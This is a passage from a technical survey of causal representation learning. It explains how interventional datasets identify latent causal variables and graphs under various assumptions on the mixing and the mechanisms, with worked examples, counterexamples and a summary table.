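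## Interventions under restricted mixing or mechanisms (2022–2026)

Most experiments produce separate datasets rather than matched pairs. Without pairs, the analyst cannot use shared noise to sort cases by intervention target, and a rival model fits the data if it matches the distribution of each dataset.

From 2022 on, researchers found four ways to compensate, each restricting the mixing function, the mechanisms or both. Three of them rely on the ratio of two densities.

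### What the ratio of two densities reveals

Suppose environment $k$ changes only the mechanism of $V_i$. The density of the observations at a point $x$ depends on how strongly the mixing function stretches space there, but this factor is the same in every environment and cancels in a ratio. The mechanisms that the intervention left alone cancel too, which leaves

$$\log \frac{p^k_X(x)}{p^0_X(x)} = \log \frac{\tilde p_i(v_i \mid v_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})}{p_i(v_i \mid v_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})}, \qquad v = f^{-1}(x).$$

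The analyst can estimate the left side from the observations alone. The right side depends only on the target and its parents. In the running example, $V_1 = U_1$ and $V_2 = 2V_1 + U_2$, three interventions give these log-ratios:

| Intervention | Log-ratio to the observational data |
|---|---|
| Raise the variance of $V_1$ from 1 to 4 | $0.375\,V_1^2 - 0.69$ |
| Replace $V_2$ with a fresh standard normal draw (perfect) | $2V_1^2 - 2V_1V_2$ |
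| Raise only the noise variance of $V_2$ from 1 to 4 | $0.375\,(V_2 - 2V_1)^2 - 0.69$ |

The last row has the same form as the top row, with $U_2 = V_2 - 2V_1$ in place of $V_1$. An analyst with only these two interventional datasets finds that $U_1$ and $U_2$ both behave like variables without parents, and so reaches the spurious ICA solution. Changing only a variable's noise is therefore a weak intervention, and the linear theories have to exclude it.

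### Linear mechanisms and linear mixing

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, assume that both the mechanisms and the mixing are linear. They compare precision matrices (inverse covariance matrices) across environments. With Gaussian noise, the log-ratio of the densities in two environments is a quadratic function of the observations, and its coefficients come from the difference between the two precision matrices. The proof uses only covariances, so the noise can have any distribution with finite variance.

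The precision matrix of a linear model is a sum with one term per variable. In the example,

$$\Theta_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The row $(1, 0)$ computes $U_1$ from the variables, and the row $(-2, 1)$ computes $U_2$. A single-node intervention swaps one term for another, so the difference of precision matrices has rank at most two. Raising the variance of $V_1$ to 4 gives

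$$\Theta_1 - \Theta_0 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.75 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank one, because the old and new terms are multiples of each other. That happens whenever the target has no parents. A perfect intervention that gives $V_2$ variance 1 changes the direction of its term from $(-2,1)$ to $(0,1)$, and the difference has rank two:

$$\Theta_2 - \Theta_0 = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

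Squires and colleagues turn this contrast into an algorithm that works down from the roots of the graph. A rank-one difference identifies a root and the combination of observations that computes it, up to scale. The algorithm then removes the directions it has found from the remaining matrices and looks for a matrix whose rank has dropped to one. In the example, removing the direction of $V_1$ from $\Theta_2 - \Theta_0$ leaves a single direction, so $V_2$ comes next. To check whether $V_1$ is an ancestor of $V_2$, the algorithm puts the direction of $V_1$ back. The rank returns to two, which shows that $V_1$ is an ancestor of $V_2$.

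At this point the analyst knows only $V_2 + cV_1$, for some unknown $c$. A perfect intervention on $V_2$ determines $c$, because it makes $V_2$ independent of $V_1$, so $V_2 + cV_1$ is uncorrelated with $V_1$ only if $c = 0$. One perfect intervention per variable plus an observational dataset therefore recovers the variables up to scale, along with the graph and its coefficients. The analyst doesn't need to know the targets. Two perfect interventions on the same variable can be detected because the difference between their precision matrices has rank one.

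If the experimenters raise only the noise variance of $V_2$, to 4, the difference is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -3 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix} = -0.75\begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This has rank one again, and the algorithm would report $U_2$ as a root. Squires and colleagues assume that such interventions do not occur. They add that the rank condition is testable, since a difference of rank three or more means that some intervention targeted more than one variable. The test can miss violations, because in a graph without arrows an intervention on two variables also gives rank two.

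The researchers tried the method on 90,000 cells from a lung cancer cell line in which biologists had overexpressed 83 mutated versions of the gene KRAS. The analysis treats every mutation as an intervention on a different latent variable, so it must return 83 latent variables. In the estimated graph, mutations at two positions that biologists already regard as drivers of cancer act on highly connected variables. Five latent variables were also associated with patients' survival in a separate dataset. The true graph is unknown. Simulations from a model fitted to ten of the mutations used between one million and 100 million cells per run, far more than the experiment had. The researchers call the biological results exploratory, which seems right.

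### How many interventions, and of which kind

Squires and colleagues also prove that one intervention per variable is necessary in the worst case. For example, if experimenters have the observational data and the dataset with the variance of $V_1$ raised to 4, but never intervene on $V_2$, the spurious ICA solution reproduces both datasets. The outcome depends on which variable is left out. An intervention on $V_2$ alone would produce a rank-two difference and reveal the arrow, although preliminary computations suggest that the coefficients would stay undetermined. If the causal variables were directly observable, $n-1$ interventions would always be enough for the graph, one fewer than the worst case requires when they are latent.

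Even with unlimited samples, soft interventions can leave the causal graph ambiguous. Suppose a third variable follows $V_3 = V_2 + V_1 + U_3$, and a soft intervention on it changes the equation to $V_3 = 2V_2 + 3V_1 + U_3$. Let $W_2 = V_2 + 2V_1$ and $W_3 = V_3 + V_1$. Then $W_3 = W_2 + U_3$ before the intervention and $W_3 = 2W_2 + U_3$ after it. The model with $W_2$ and $W_3$ has no arrow from $V_1$ to $W_3$, yet it fits every dataset, including those with soft interventions on $V_1$ and $V_2$. So one soft intervention per variable can't distinguish the chain $V_1 \to V_2 \to V_3$ from the same chain with an added arrow $V_1 \to V_3$. Squires and colleagues prove that the ancestor relations (the graph's transitive closure) are recoverable.

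Recovery can also fail if the observational dataset is missing. Suppose the experimenters keep only the two interventional datasets above, one with the variance of $V_1$ raised to 4 and one with $V_2$ replaced by a fresh draw. Their covariance matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 8 \\ 8 & 17 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The principal components of the left-hand matrix are uncorrelated in both datasets, with variances 20.8 and 0.19 in one and 1 and 1 in the other. Both datasets therefore also fit a rival model in which the components are the causal variables, no arrow connects them, and each experiment changed the variance of one component. The missing dataset would rule this model out, because the model predicts a variance of 1 there for the larger component and the true value is 5.8. A rival model of this kind exists for any two Gaussian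 datasets on two variables, since a linear map can always make two covariance matrices diagonal at once. According to Squires and colleagues, identifying $n$ latent variables requires $n+1$ datasets in the worst case.

### Polynomial mixing and interventions that fix a value

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, use the support (the set of possible values) instead of densities. As with observational data, polynomial mixing determines the latent variables up to an affine map. Interventions that hold a variable constant then undo this map.

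Suppose one dataset holds $V_2$ at 0. The analyst trains a model that requires one learned coordinate to be constant across that dataset, without specifying which variable it represents or the constant's value. After the polynomial step, the coordinate has the form $aV_1 + eV_2 + b$. Because $V_2$ is fixed and $V_1$ still varies, the coordinate is constant only if $a = 0$, so it equals $V_2$ up to shift and scale. The constraint rules out the noise term $U_2$, which equals $-2V_1$ when $V_2 = 0$ and therefore varies. In the light tunnel, the equivalent experiment would hold the red LED at one brightness while the other settings vary.

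The argument holds for any graph, including one with cycles, and for any distribution in which the other variables still vary in every direction. It doesn't require an experiment, since selecting the photographs that share one background colour has the same effect on the support. Each variable needs its own dataset in which its value is fixed. Once the variables are known, the analyst can look for the graph with ordinary causal discovery.

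An intervention that sets a latent variable to a new random value, rather than a fixed one, gives a weaker signal because no coordinate is constant. Ahuja and colleagues give an example in which the position of one ball limits where a second ball can lie. A perfect intervention on the second ball removes the limit, so the set of possible joint positions becomes a rectangle. Such changes let them recover the target only up to mixing with a few other variables.

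Under the polynomial assumption, the proof requires at least as many observed variables as the polynomial has terms. For five latent variables, that is 56 at degree 3 and 3,003 at degree 10. Images easily meet this requirement, and Ahuja and colleagues relax it for polynomials with few terms.

A deeper problem is that polynomials, like ReLU networks, can also closely approximate wrong solutions. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* that this usually takes a higher degree than approximating the true solution. Preferring low degrees helps if the true mixing function is easier to approximate than every wrong solution, but this is hard to verify.

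When the mixing function isn't polynomial, setting each latent variable to a single fixed value is not enough to recover the variables. Buchholz and colleagues give a counterexample with two independent standard normal variables and two interventions, each of which sets one variable to 0. The interventional data lie on the two axes. A map that leaves points near the axes unchanged and rearranges those inside the four quadrants, without changing their density, preserves the observational dataset and both interventional ones. Ahuja and colleagues show that using many different fixed values per variable gives approximate recovery. In their experiments on rendered images, one value per variable was also not enough.

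### Linear mixing and sparse score differences

A third approach keeps the mixing linear and allows mechanisms of any form. It uses the score function, the gradient of the log-density, which exists for any smooth distribution. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici and Acartürk, 2023) introduced the idea, and *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) developed it into the general theory.

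Because an intervention on $V_i$ changes a single factor of the density, the scores before and after it differ only in the coordinates of $V_i$ and its parents. Take the nonlinear model $V_2 = V_1^2 + U_2$ with standard normal noise. Raising the variance of $V_1$ to 4 changes the score by $(0.75V_1,\ 0)$. Replacing $V_2$ with a fresh standard normal draw changes it by

$$\left(2V_1^3 - 2V_1V_2,\ \ -V_1^2\right).$$

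For linear Gaussian models, the score difference is just the difference of precision matrices multiplied by $-V$, so this approach generalises the linear one.

The analyst sees only the counterparts of these vectors for the observations. With mixing $X = GV$, the fixed matrix $G^\top$ relates the two, so the analyst can search for the unmixing that makes the differences as sparse as possible. The algorithm starts with the leaves, the variables without children, and looks for a direction along which the score difference vanishes in every interventional dataset except one. In the example, the direction $(0,1)$ does this, because it cancels the change caused by intervening on $V_1$ but not the one caused by intervening on $V_2$. No direction does the reverse. So $V_2$ is a leaf, and the algorithm moves on to the remaining variables.

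Varici and colleagues prove that one perfect intervention per variable recovers the exact graph and the variables up to scale, whatever the mechanisms. With soft interventions, as in the linear case, the general guarantee is recovery of the ancestor relations and of each variable up to a linear mixture with its ancestors.

Nonlinear mechanisms improve on this. In the example with $W_2$ and $W_3$, adding a multiple of $V_1$ to the other variables absorbed its linear effect on $V_3$, but it can't absorb a nonlinear effect. If the mechanisms are sufficiently nonlinear, soft interventions recover the exact graph. Varici and Acartürk show that two-layer neural networks are usually nonlinear enough. Each variable then stays mixed only with the parents that "surround" it, meaning those that also directly affect all of its children. In the chain $V_1 \to V_2 \to V_3$, the analyst recovers $V_2$ exactly,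 because $V_1$ doesn't directly affect $V_3$, but recovers $V_3$ only up to an added multiple of $V_2$.

The theory requires each intervention to change the target's score and each parent's score by amounts that aren't constant multiples of each other. Changing only the noise variance violates this condition in a linear Gaussian model. It satisfies the condition in the nonlinear example, where the target's score changes by $0.75(V_2 - V_1^2)$ and the parent's by $-2V_1$ times that amount, so their ratio varies with $V_1$. The violation therefore comes from the linearity of the mechanism.

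Zhang, Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under polynomial mixing and nonlinear mechanisms, one soft intervention per variable recovers the ancestor relations. Varici and colleagues note that the guarantee becomes stronger if the graph is a polytree, which has no loops even when one ignores the direction of the arrows. For the graph, this is expected because a polytree has no shortcuts, so its ancestor relations determine every arrow. Also in 2023, Jin and Syrgkanis reached the guarantee with surrounding parents for linear non-Gaussian models by using several different soft interventions on the same variable. A second change to the equation for $V_3$ would generally break the coincidence that let $W_2$ and $W_3$ hide an arrow.

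### Gaussian variables under any mixing

A linear mixing function is a poor model of how a camera produces an image. Buchholz and colleagues instead allow any smooth invertible mixing function but require the latent variables to follow a linear Gaussian model.

Their proof again uses the log-ratio, which for Gaussian variables is a quadratic function of the latent variables, however complicated the mixing. Suppose a rival model with variables $Z$ fits the same data, and one dataset changes the variance of the root $V_1$. Both models must give the same log-ratio at every observation, so a multiple of $Z_1^2$ equals a multiple of $V_1^2$, and $Z_1$ must be $V_1$ times a constant. This excludes the swirling maps that make nonlinear ICA unidentifiable, because they would bend the level sets of $V_1^2$. Continuing down the causal order, the proof shows that the whole rival model is a linear transformation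 of the true one. The theorem of Squires and colleagues then applies, so one perfect intervention per variable recovers the graph, and recovers the variables up to scale. Soft interventions that are not noise-only recover the ancestor relations. The interventions may also shift the mean, and the analyst needn't know their targets.

If every intervention on a variable with parents changes only its noise, the latent variables can still be recovered up to a linear map, but Buchholz and colleagues show that every acyclic graph is then compatible with the data. With $n-2$ interventions, even recovery up to a linear map fails, and it is not known whether $n-1$ are enough for this.

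The Gaussian assumption restricts the model when several datasets share a mixing function. A flexible enough mixing function can turn Gaussian variables into almost any distribution in a single dataset, but across several datasets the log-ratios must all be quadratic in the same variables. In another counterexample, without the Gaussian assumption, two independent variables are uniform between $-1$ and 1, and each of two perfect interventions spreads one of them over the range from $-3$ to 3. A model with an arrow, $W_2 = W_1 + U_2$, produces the same three datasets through a suitable nonlinear mixing function. One perfect intervention per variable is therefore not enough when both the mixing and the distribution are unrestricted, and theorems for that case use two per variable.

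The training method follows from the proof. A classifier that learns to tell observational samples from interventional ones learns the log-ratio of their densities. Buchholz and colleagues build a neural network whose last layer has the quadratic form that the theory prescribes, so the layers below have to compute the latent variables. They add penalties that push the graph to be sparse and free of cycles.

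In simulations with ten latent variables, 100 observed variables and a random neural network as the mixing function, the method reached an MCC of 0.98 and made 1.6 graph errors on average, compared with 18.6 for an empty graph. An ordinary variational autoencoder reached an MCC of 0.62. On rendered images of ten balls, whose 20 coordinates were the latent variables, the method's MCC was 0.89 and its graph had 11 errors, compared with 37 for an empty graph. The graph error counts are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold for drawing an arrow so that the number of arrows matched the expected number.

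In practice, the method also depends on interventions that shift means, which the theorem doesn't require. When the interventions changed only variances, the same kind of network scored an MCC of 0.05 on linearly mixed data, while a version restricted to linear unmixing scored 0.90. Buchholz and colleagues attribute the failure to a training objective with many poor local solutions, where gradient descent gets stuck.

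### Several targets at once

Drugs and gene edits often affect variables other than the intended one. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) extends the score approach to datasets in which each intervention acts on an unknown set of variables, again with linear mixing.

The idea is to combine datasets until single-variable effects emerge. In the running example, let one dataset raise the variance of $V_1$ to 4 and also replace $V_2$ with a fresh standard normal draw. Its precision matrix differs from the observational one by

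$$\begin{pmatrix} -4.75 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.75 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtracting the difference for a dataset that targets $V_1$ alone leaves the effect of the intervention on $V_2$. In general, the analyst needs $n$ datasets whose target sets, written as columns of zeros and ones, are linearly independent. For three variables, the sets $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ qualify, even though no experiment isolates a variable. The sets $\{1,2\}$, $\{3\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$ fail because the last is the sum of the other two, and the effects on variables 1 and 2 cannot be separated when the two are always targeted together.

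Under this condition, the guarantees are the same as for single targets. Perfect interventions recover the variables up to scale when the noise is additive, and the exact graph under a form of faithfulness. Soft interventions recover the ancestor relations. The subtraction works only if a variable receives the same new mechanism every time it is a target, which seems unlikely to hold for two drugs that affect the same protein in different ways. For interventions that fix values, Bing and colleagues (2024) proved that the variables can be recovered with multiple targets, under conditions on how the target sets overlap.

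### More latent variables than measurements

The methods above all assume that the observations determine the latent variables. If there are fewer measurements than latent variables, even a known linear mixing can't be inverted, and the covariance matrix has too few entries to determine the model's parameters. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) handles this case using higher-order cumulants, which extend the covariance to products of three or more variables and are zero for Gaussian noise.

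In a linear model, each noise variable $U_j$ adds one term to such a cumulant, built from the column of $U_j$'s total effects on the measurements. With enough measurements and a high enough order, the sum can be split into these terms in only one way, even when there are more terms than measurements. A perfect intervention changes some of the columns. In the running example, a perfect intervention on $V_2$ changes the column for $U_1$ from $(1,2)$ to $(1,0)$. The difference, $(0,2)$, is the effect of $V_1$ on $V_2$ multiplied by the column of $V_2$'s direct effects on the measurements.

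One perfect intervention per latent variable is still enough to identify the graph, the coefficients and the mixing matrix, but not the values of the latent variables in an individual case. Estimating high-order cumulants also takes many samples, because a few extreme observations dominate the estimates.

### Graphs with feedback loops

Prices, power grids and interacting populations settle into equilibria in which variables affect one another in both directions. Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, study linear systems of this kind, $V = BV + U$, observed through an unknown linear mixing $X = HV$. If each of two variables raises the other by half of its own change, a unit push on $V_1$ raises $V_1$ by 1.33 and $V_2$ by 0.67 in total, and the measurements reflect only these totals.

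Without interventions, the interactions $B$ are completely undetermined for two or more variables. As in the acyclic case, ICA with non-Gaussian noise recovers only the total effect of each noise term on each measurement, here $H(I-B)^{-1}$, and cannot separate the sensors $H$ from the interactions $B$. Shifts in the inputs don't help, for the same reason that noise-only interventions fail in acyclic models. Changing a variable's mechanism helps, provided the analyst can match the noise terms across environments.

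For this setting, Dadgostari and Nazemi show that interventions on $n-1$ variables suffice if the remaining variable directly affects all the others, and that otherwise all $n$ variables need an intervention. The acyclic running example follows this rule too. Under non-Gaussian noise, an intervention on $V_2$ alone is enough, since $V_1$ directly affects $V_2$ and the change in the equation for $V_2$ reveals $V_1$. An intervention on $V_1$ alone leaves the 2 in that equation undetermined.

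### Assumptions, interventions and results compared

In the table, "ancestors" means the transitive closure of the graph, with each variable possibly mixed with its ancestors. Every row also assumes an observational dataset.

| Work | Mechanisms | Mixing | Interventions | What the analyst recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect per variable | Variables up to scale; graph |
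| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One soft per variable, not noise-only | Ancestors |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any | Polynomial | One fixed value per variable | Variables up to shift and scale |
| Zhang, Squires and colleagues | Nonlinear | Polynomial | One soft per variable | Ancestors; more for polytrees |
| Varici and colleagues, single targets | Any | Linear | One perfect per variable | Variables up to scale; graph |
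| Varici and colleagues, single targets | Sufficiently nonlinear | Linear | One soft per variable | Graph; variables mixed with surrounding parents |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear Gaussian | Any smooth invertible | One perfect per variable | Variables up to scale; graph |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear Gaussian | Any smooth invertible | One soft per variable, not noise-only | Ancestors |
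| Varici and colleagues, multiple targets | Any with additive noise | Linear | Perfect, with $n$ linearly independent target sets | Variables up to scale; graph under faithfulness |
| *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* | Linear non-Gaussian | Linear, possibly fewer measurements than variables | One perfect per variable | Graph, coefficients and mixing matrix |
| Dadgostari and Nazemi | Linear non-Gaussian, with feedback | Linear | A mechanism change on all variables, or on all but one that directly affects the rest | Interactions and mixing matrix |

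## Interventions with no parametric restrictions (2023–2026)

When the mixing function and the mechanisms can both take any smooth form, a wrong model can still fit the data from one perfect intervention per variable, as Buchholz and colleagues showed with a counterexample using uniform distributions. Inside the square where the latent variables were originally uniform, each intervention only divides the density by three, so the interventional datasets add no information there beyond the observational one. Theorems for the unrestricted case rule out such cases by requiring each target's densities before and after the intervention to differ in shape.

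Componentwise recovery is still the best possible result, because von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in 2023 that interventional data can't remove the freedom to relabel and rescale the variables. For example, an intervention that draws $V_2$ from a standard normal also draws $Z_2 = -5V_2$ from a normal with variance 25. The theorems below show when no other ambiguity remains.

### Two variables, one intervention each

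For two latent variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that three datasets are enough to recover them: one observational and one from a perfect intervention on each variable. The analyst needs to know which dataset is observational, but not which variable each intervention targeted. The densities must be smooth and positive everywhere, the distribution must be faithful to the graph, and two further conditions that arise from the proof must hold.

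Suppose the truth is $V_1 \to V_2$, and a rival model with variables $Z_1 \to Z_2$ fits all three datasets. Let $\psi$ be the map that turns the rival's variables back into the true ones, $V = \psi(Z)$. In every dataset $e$, the rival's density $q^e$ and the true density $p^e$ satisfy the change-of-variables formula

$$q^e(z) = p^e(\psi(z))\,\lvert\det J_\psi(z)\rvert.$$

The last factor, the volume stretch, cancels in a ratio of two datasets, as in the restricted theories.

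Assume first that the rival attaches each intervention to the right variable. Dividing the dataset with the intervention on $V_1$ by the observational one leaves

$$\frac{\tilde q_1(z_1)}{q_1(z_1)} = \frac{\tilde p_1(\psi_1(z))}{p_1(\psi_1(z))},$$

where the tilde marks the density after the intervention. The left side doesn't change with $z_2$, so the right side can't either. Write $w(v_1)$ for the ratio of the new density of $V_1$ to the old one. By the chain rule,

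$$w'(v_1)\cdot\frac{\partial v_1}{\partial z_2} = 0, \quad \text{with } v_1 = \psi_1(z).$$

If the slope of $w$ is never zero, the other factor must be zero, and $V_1$ depends on $Z_1$ alone. In the running example, an intervention that moves the mean of $V_1$ from 0 to 2 gives a log-ratio of $2V_1 - 2$, whose slope is 2 everywhere. The log-ratio of the two densities therefore gives $V_1$ up to shift and scale.

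The dataset with the intervention on $V_2$ takes care of the other variable. After the terms for $V_1$ cancel, it gives

$$\tilde q_2(z_2) = \tilde p_2(\psi_2(z_1, z_2))\,\left\lvert\frac{\partial \psi_2}{\partial z_2}(z_1,z_2)\right\rvert.$$

For each fixed $z_1$, $\psi_2$ maps the distribution $\tilde q_2$ to $\tilde p_2$. By the measure-preservation lemma from the theory of matched pairs, $\psi_2$ must be the same for every $z_1$, so $V_2$ depends on $Z_2$ alone. This step needs perfect interventions, because after a soft one both densities would still depend on the parent, and $\psi_2$ could vary with $z_1$ to compensate. Since the variables match one to one, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are dependent exactly when $V_1$ and $V_2$ are, and faithfulness then implies that the rival model has the same arrow.

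### Interventions attached to the wrong variables

The rival may also have the labels swapped, with $Z_2$ as the target where the experimenters changed $V_1$, and $Z_1$ as the target where they changed $V_2$. Dividing by the observational dataset now gives

$$s_1(z_1) = \frac{\tilde p_2(v_2)}{p_2(v_2 \mid v_1)}, \qquad s_2(z_1, z_2) = w(v_1),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the rival's own ratios of new to old density for $Z_1$ and $Z_2$.

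Differentiating no longer separates the variables, because the left-hand equation relates $z_1$ to both true variables. These equations therefore allow every variable in $Z$ to be a mixture of the variables in $V$.

The way out is to follow one quantity across datasets. Let $R = \tilde p_2(V_2)/p_2(V_2 \mid V_1)$. In the rival model, $R$ is a function of $Z_1$. The dataset in which the experimenters changed $V_1$ comes, in the rival model, from an intervention on $Z_2$, which leaves the distribution of $Z_1$ as it was. So $R$ would need to have the same distribution in that dataset as in the observational one. The genericity condition is that it does not. Formally, there is a continuous function $\varphi$ with

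$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{observational}}\!\left[\varphi(R)\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{V_1\ \text{intervened}}\!\left[\varphi(R)\right].$$

The function $\varphi$ serves only to show that two distributions differ. A linear $\varphi$ cannot do this, because the mean of $R$ is 1 whatever happens to $V_1$, but the logarithm usually works. In the running example, if the intervention on $V_2$ replaces it with a fresh standard normal draw, $\log R$ equals $2V_1^2 - 2V_1V_2$. Its mean is $-2$ in the observational data and $-8$ once an intervention raises the variance of $V_1$ to 4, so no rival with swapped labels fits.

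von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that genericity should hold for randomly chosen mechanisms and can fail only if the old and new ones are fine-tuned to each other. They compare it to results on telling cause from effect in nonlinear observational data, which also hold except for a set of pathological cases. Here is one such case. Let $V_1$ have mean 1 and variance 1, and let the intervention flip its mean to $-1$, with everything else as before. Then $\log R = -2V_1^2 - 2V_1U_2$, and flipping the sign of $V_1$ leaves its distribution unchanged because $U_2$ is symmetric.

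A rival model that reproduces all three distributions is now easy to build. Its $Z_1$ is $R$, and its $Z_2$ is the rank of $V_1$ among the cases with the same $R$ in the dataset where the experimenters changed $V_1$. It fails only on the line $V_1 = 0$, where $R$ is 1 whatever the value of $V_2$, so $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ don't determine $V_2$ there and the map isn't invertible. If the intervention had moved the mean to $-1.1$, the means of $\log R$ would be $-4$ and $-4.42$, and the rival would no longer fit. An exact sign flip is a special case, but an experimenter who reverses a voltage might well produce something close to it, and with finite data an approximate flip may be hard to tell from an exact one.

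### Where the old and new densities coincide

The condition on the slope of the density ratio has a name, interventional discrepancy, from Liang, Kekić and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Component Analysis*. They study an easier problem in which the analyst already has the causal graph and the intervention targets, and needs only the variables. The condition is that, for each target,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial v_i}\log p_i(v_i \mid v_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}) \neq \frac{\partial}{\partial v_i}\log \tilde p_i(v_i) \quad \text{almost everywhere},$$

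where "almost everywhere" allows exceptions of probability zero. (For soft interventions, the parents appear on the right as well.)

Their counterexample shows how recovery can fail without it. Two independent variables each have a density with a flat stretch, for example of height 0.2 between $-1$ and 1, and each intervention changes the density only outside that stretch. All three joint densities then equal 0.04 throughout the square. The points inside the unit disc can be rotated about the origin, by an angle that depends on their distance from it and falls smoothly to zero at the rim, without changing any of the three distributions. If points at distance 0.5 make a quarter turn, $(0.5, 0)$ moves to $(0, 0.5)$. Inside the disc, each learned variable then depends on both true ones. With these numbers, about 13% of cases lie in the disc, and for them the variables stay mixed however much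 data there is, even though the analyst has the right graph and intervention targets.

This happens even if the densities aren't flat, whenever the intervention multiplies the density by a constant over some interval for both variables, as in the uniform counterexample.

The two-variable theorem uses a stricter version of the condition, which requires a nonzero slope at every point. Read literally, this excludes every linear Gaussian model with an arrow. For example, if $V_2 = 2V_1 + U_2$ and the intervention draws $V_2$ from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, the log-ratio has slope $2 - 2v_1$ in the direction of $v_2$, which is zero on the line $v_1 = 1$. The stricter condition seems to be there to simplify the proof. A continuous derivative that is zero everywhere off a line is also zero on it, so requiring a nonzero slope almost everywhere should be enough.

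Liang and colleagues prove componentwise recovery for any number of variables when the graph and intervention targets are known, using observational data and one perfect intervention on each variable. The proof works down the causal order. The density ratio for $V_i$ involves only $V_i$ and its parents, so the vanishing-derivative argument shows that the $i$-th learned variable can depend only on $V_i$ and its ancestors. The lemma then removes the ancestors. This last step does not work with soft interventions, so in the chain $V_1 \to V_2 \to V_3$, the third learned variable may mix all three. Six sufficiently varied soft interventions on $V_3$ would reduce the mixture to $V_3$ and its parent $V_2$.

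Even when the graph is known, componentwise recovery fails if any variable with a parent is never intervened on. If the graph has no arrows, $n-1$ interventions are enough but $n-2$ are not. The theory also covers interventions that always target several variables together, but it recovers those variables only as a block. For the same chain, one perfect intervention on $V_1$ and three on the pair $(V_2, V_3)$ recover $V_1$ separately and the pair as a block. The negative results carry over directly to the harder problem with an unknown graph, but the positive ones don't, because they assume that the variables' labels aren't swapped.

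### Two interventions on every variable

Swapped labels also drop out if the analyst has two different perfect interventions on each variable and can tell which datasets share a target. von Kügelgen and colleagues prove componentwise recovery in that case for any number of variables, with no observational dataset. Write $p_i'$ and $p_i''$ for the two new densities of $V_i$, and $q_j'$ and $q_j''$ for those of the rival variable $Z_j$ that the rival takes to be the target. Dividing one dataset by the other gives

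$$\frac{q_j'(z_j)}{q_j''(z_j)} = \frac{p_i'(\psi_i(z))}{p_i''(\psi_i(z))}.$$

The interventions are perfect, so neither side contains the parents of $V_i$ or its original mechanism. The derivative with respect to every other $z$ is zero, so $V_i$ is a function of $Z_j$ alone. The proof doesn't need the measure-preservation lemma. In the running example, two datasets in which $V_2$ is normal with variance 1 and mean 2 or 0 have a log-ratio of $2V_2 - 2$, which doesn't depend on $V_1$. The log-ratio between observational data and a single intervention on $V_2$ was $2V_1^2 - 2V_1V_2$, which does.

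Recovering the graph takes one more argument. Suppose $V_i \to V_j$, but the rival has no arrow between their counterparts. In a dataset with an intervention on $V_i$, the rival's graph then implies that the two counterparts are independent given the parents of $V_j$'s counterpart. Since each variable is a rescaled version of its counterpart, $V_i$ and $V_j$ would be independent given some other variables, which violates faithfulness. Extra pairs of datasets don't affect the result. If two pairs intervene on the same $V_i$ but the rival assigned them to different variables, $V_i$ would have to be a function of each of those variables alone, which is only possible if $V_i$ is constant.

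Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that, for single-node interventions, knowing which datasets share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to relabelling. Hidden variables have no names to begin with, so "unknown" in the title of the 2023 paper is a weaker condition than it seems. It is hard to know which datasets share a target when, for instance, two drugs may or may not act on the same process.

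*General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for the pairing. It assumes observational data plus two perfect interventions per variable, in two sets of datasets that the analyst can't match up. For each variable, any two of the original density and the two new ones must satisfy interventional discrepancy. If the analyst wrongly matches a dataset in which $V_1$ has mean 2 with one in which $V_2$ is a fresh standard normal draw, the log-ratio is $2V_1 - 2 - 2V_1^2 + 2V_1V_2$. Because this is a single function of the observation, the analyst could mistake it for a rescaled causal variable. The observational dataset makes it possible to detect such mismatches.

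The observational data also make faithfulness unnecessary. Varıcı and colleagues consider this an advantage because the assumption is hard to verify and hinders algorithms. The earlier example of a cancelled influence, $V_3 = V_2 - 2V_1 + U_3$, shows why the assumption isn't needed. Here $V_3$ is independent of $V_1$, but the density ratio between the observational data and a perfect intervention on $V_3$ still contains $V_1$, since the original mechanism does. Without observational data, their version of the theorem needs both the pairing and faithfulness, as the 2023 result does.

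The proof comes with an algorithm that provably recovers the variables and the graph, given exact score functions. The algorithm extends the score-based approach beyond linear mixing. When two datasets are correctly matched, their scores differ only in the coordinate of the shared target, so the algorithm can search for an encoder that confines each difference to one coordinate.

### The graph without the variables

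Recovering only the causal graph requires weaker assumptions. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) allows noisy, non-invertible mixing and an unknown number of hidden variables. It requires one perfect intervention on each hidden variable, whose targets can be unknown, and measurements that don't influence one another.

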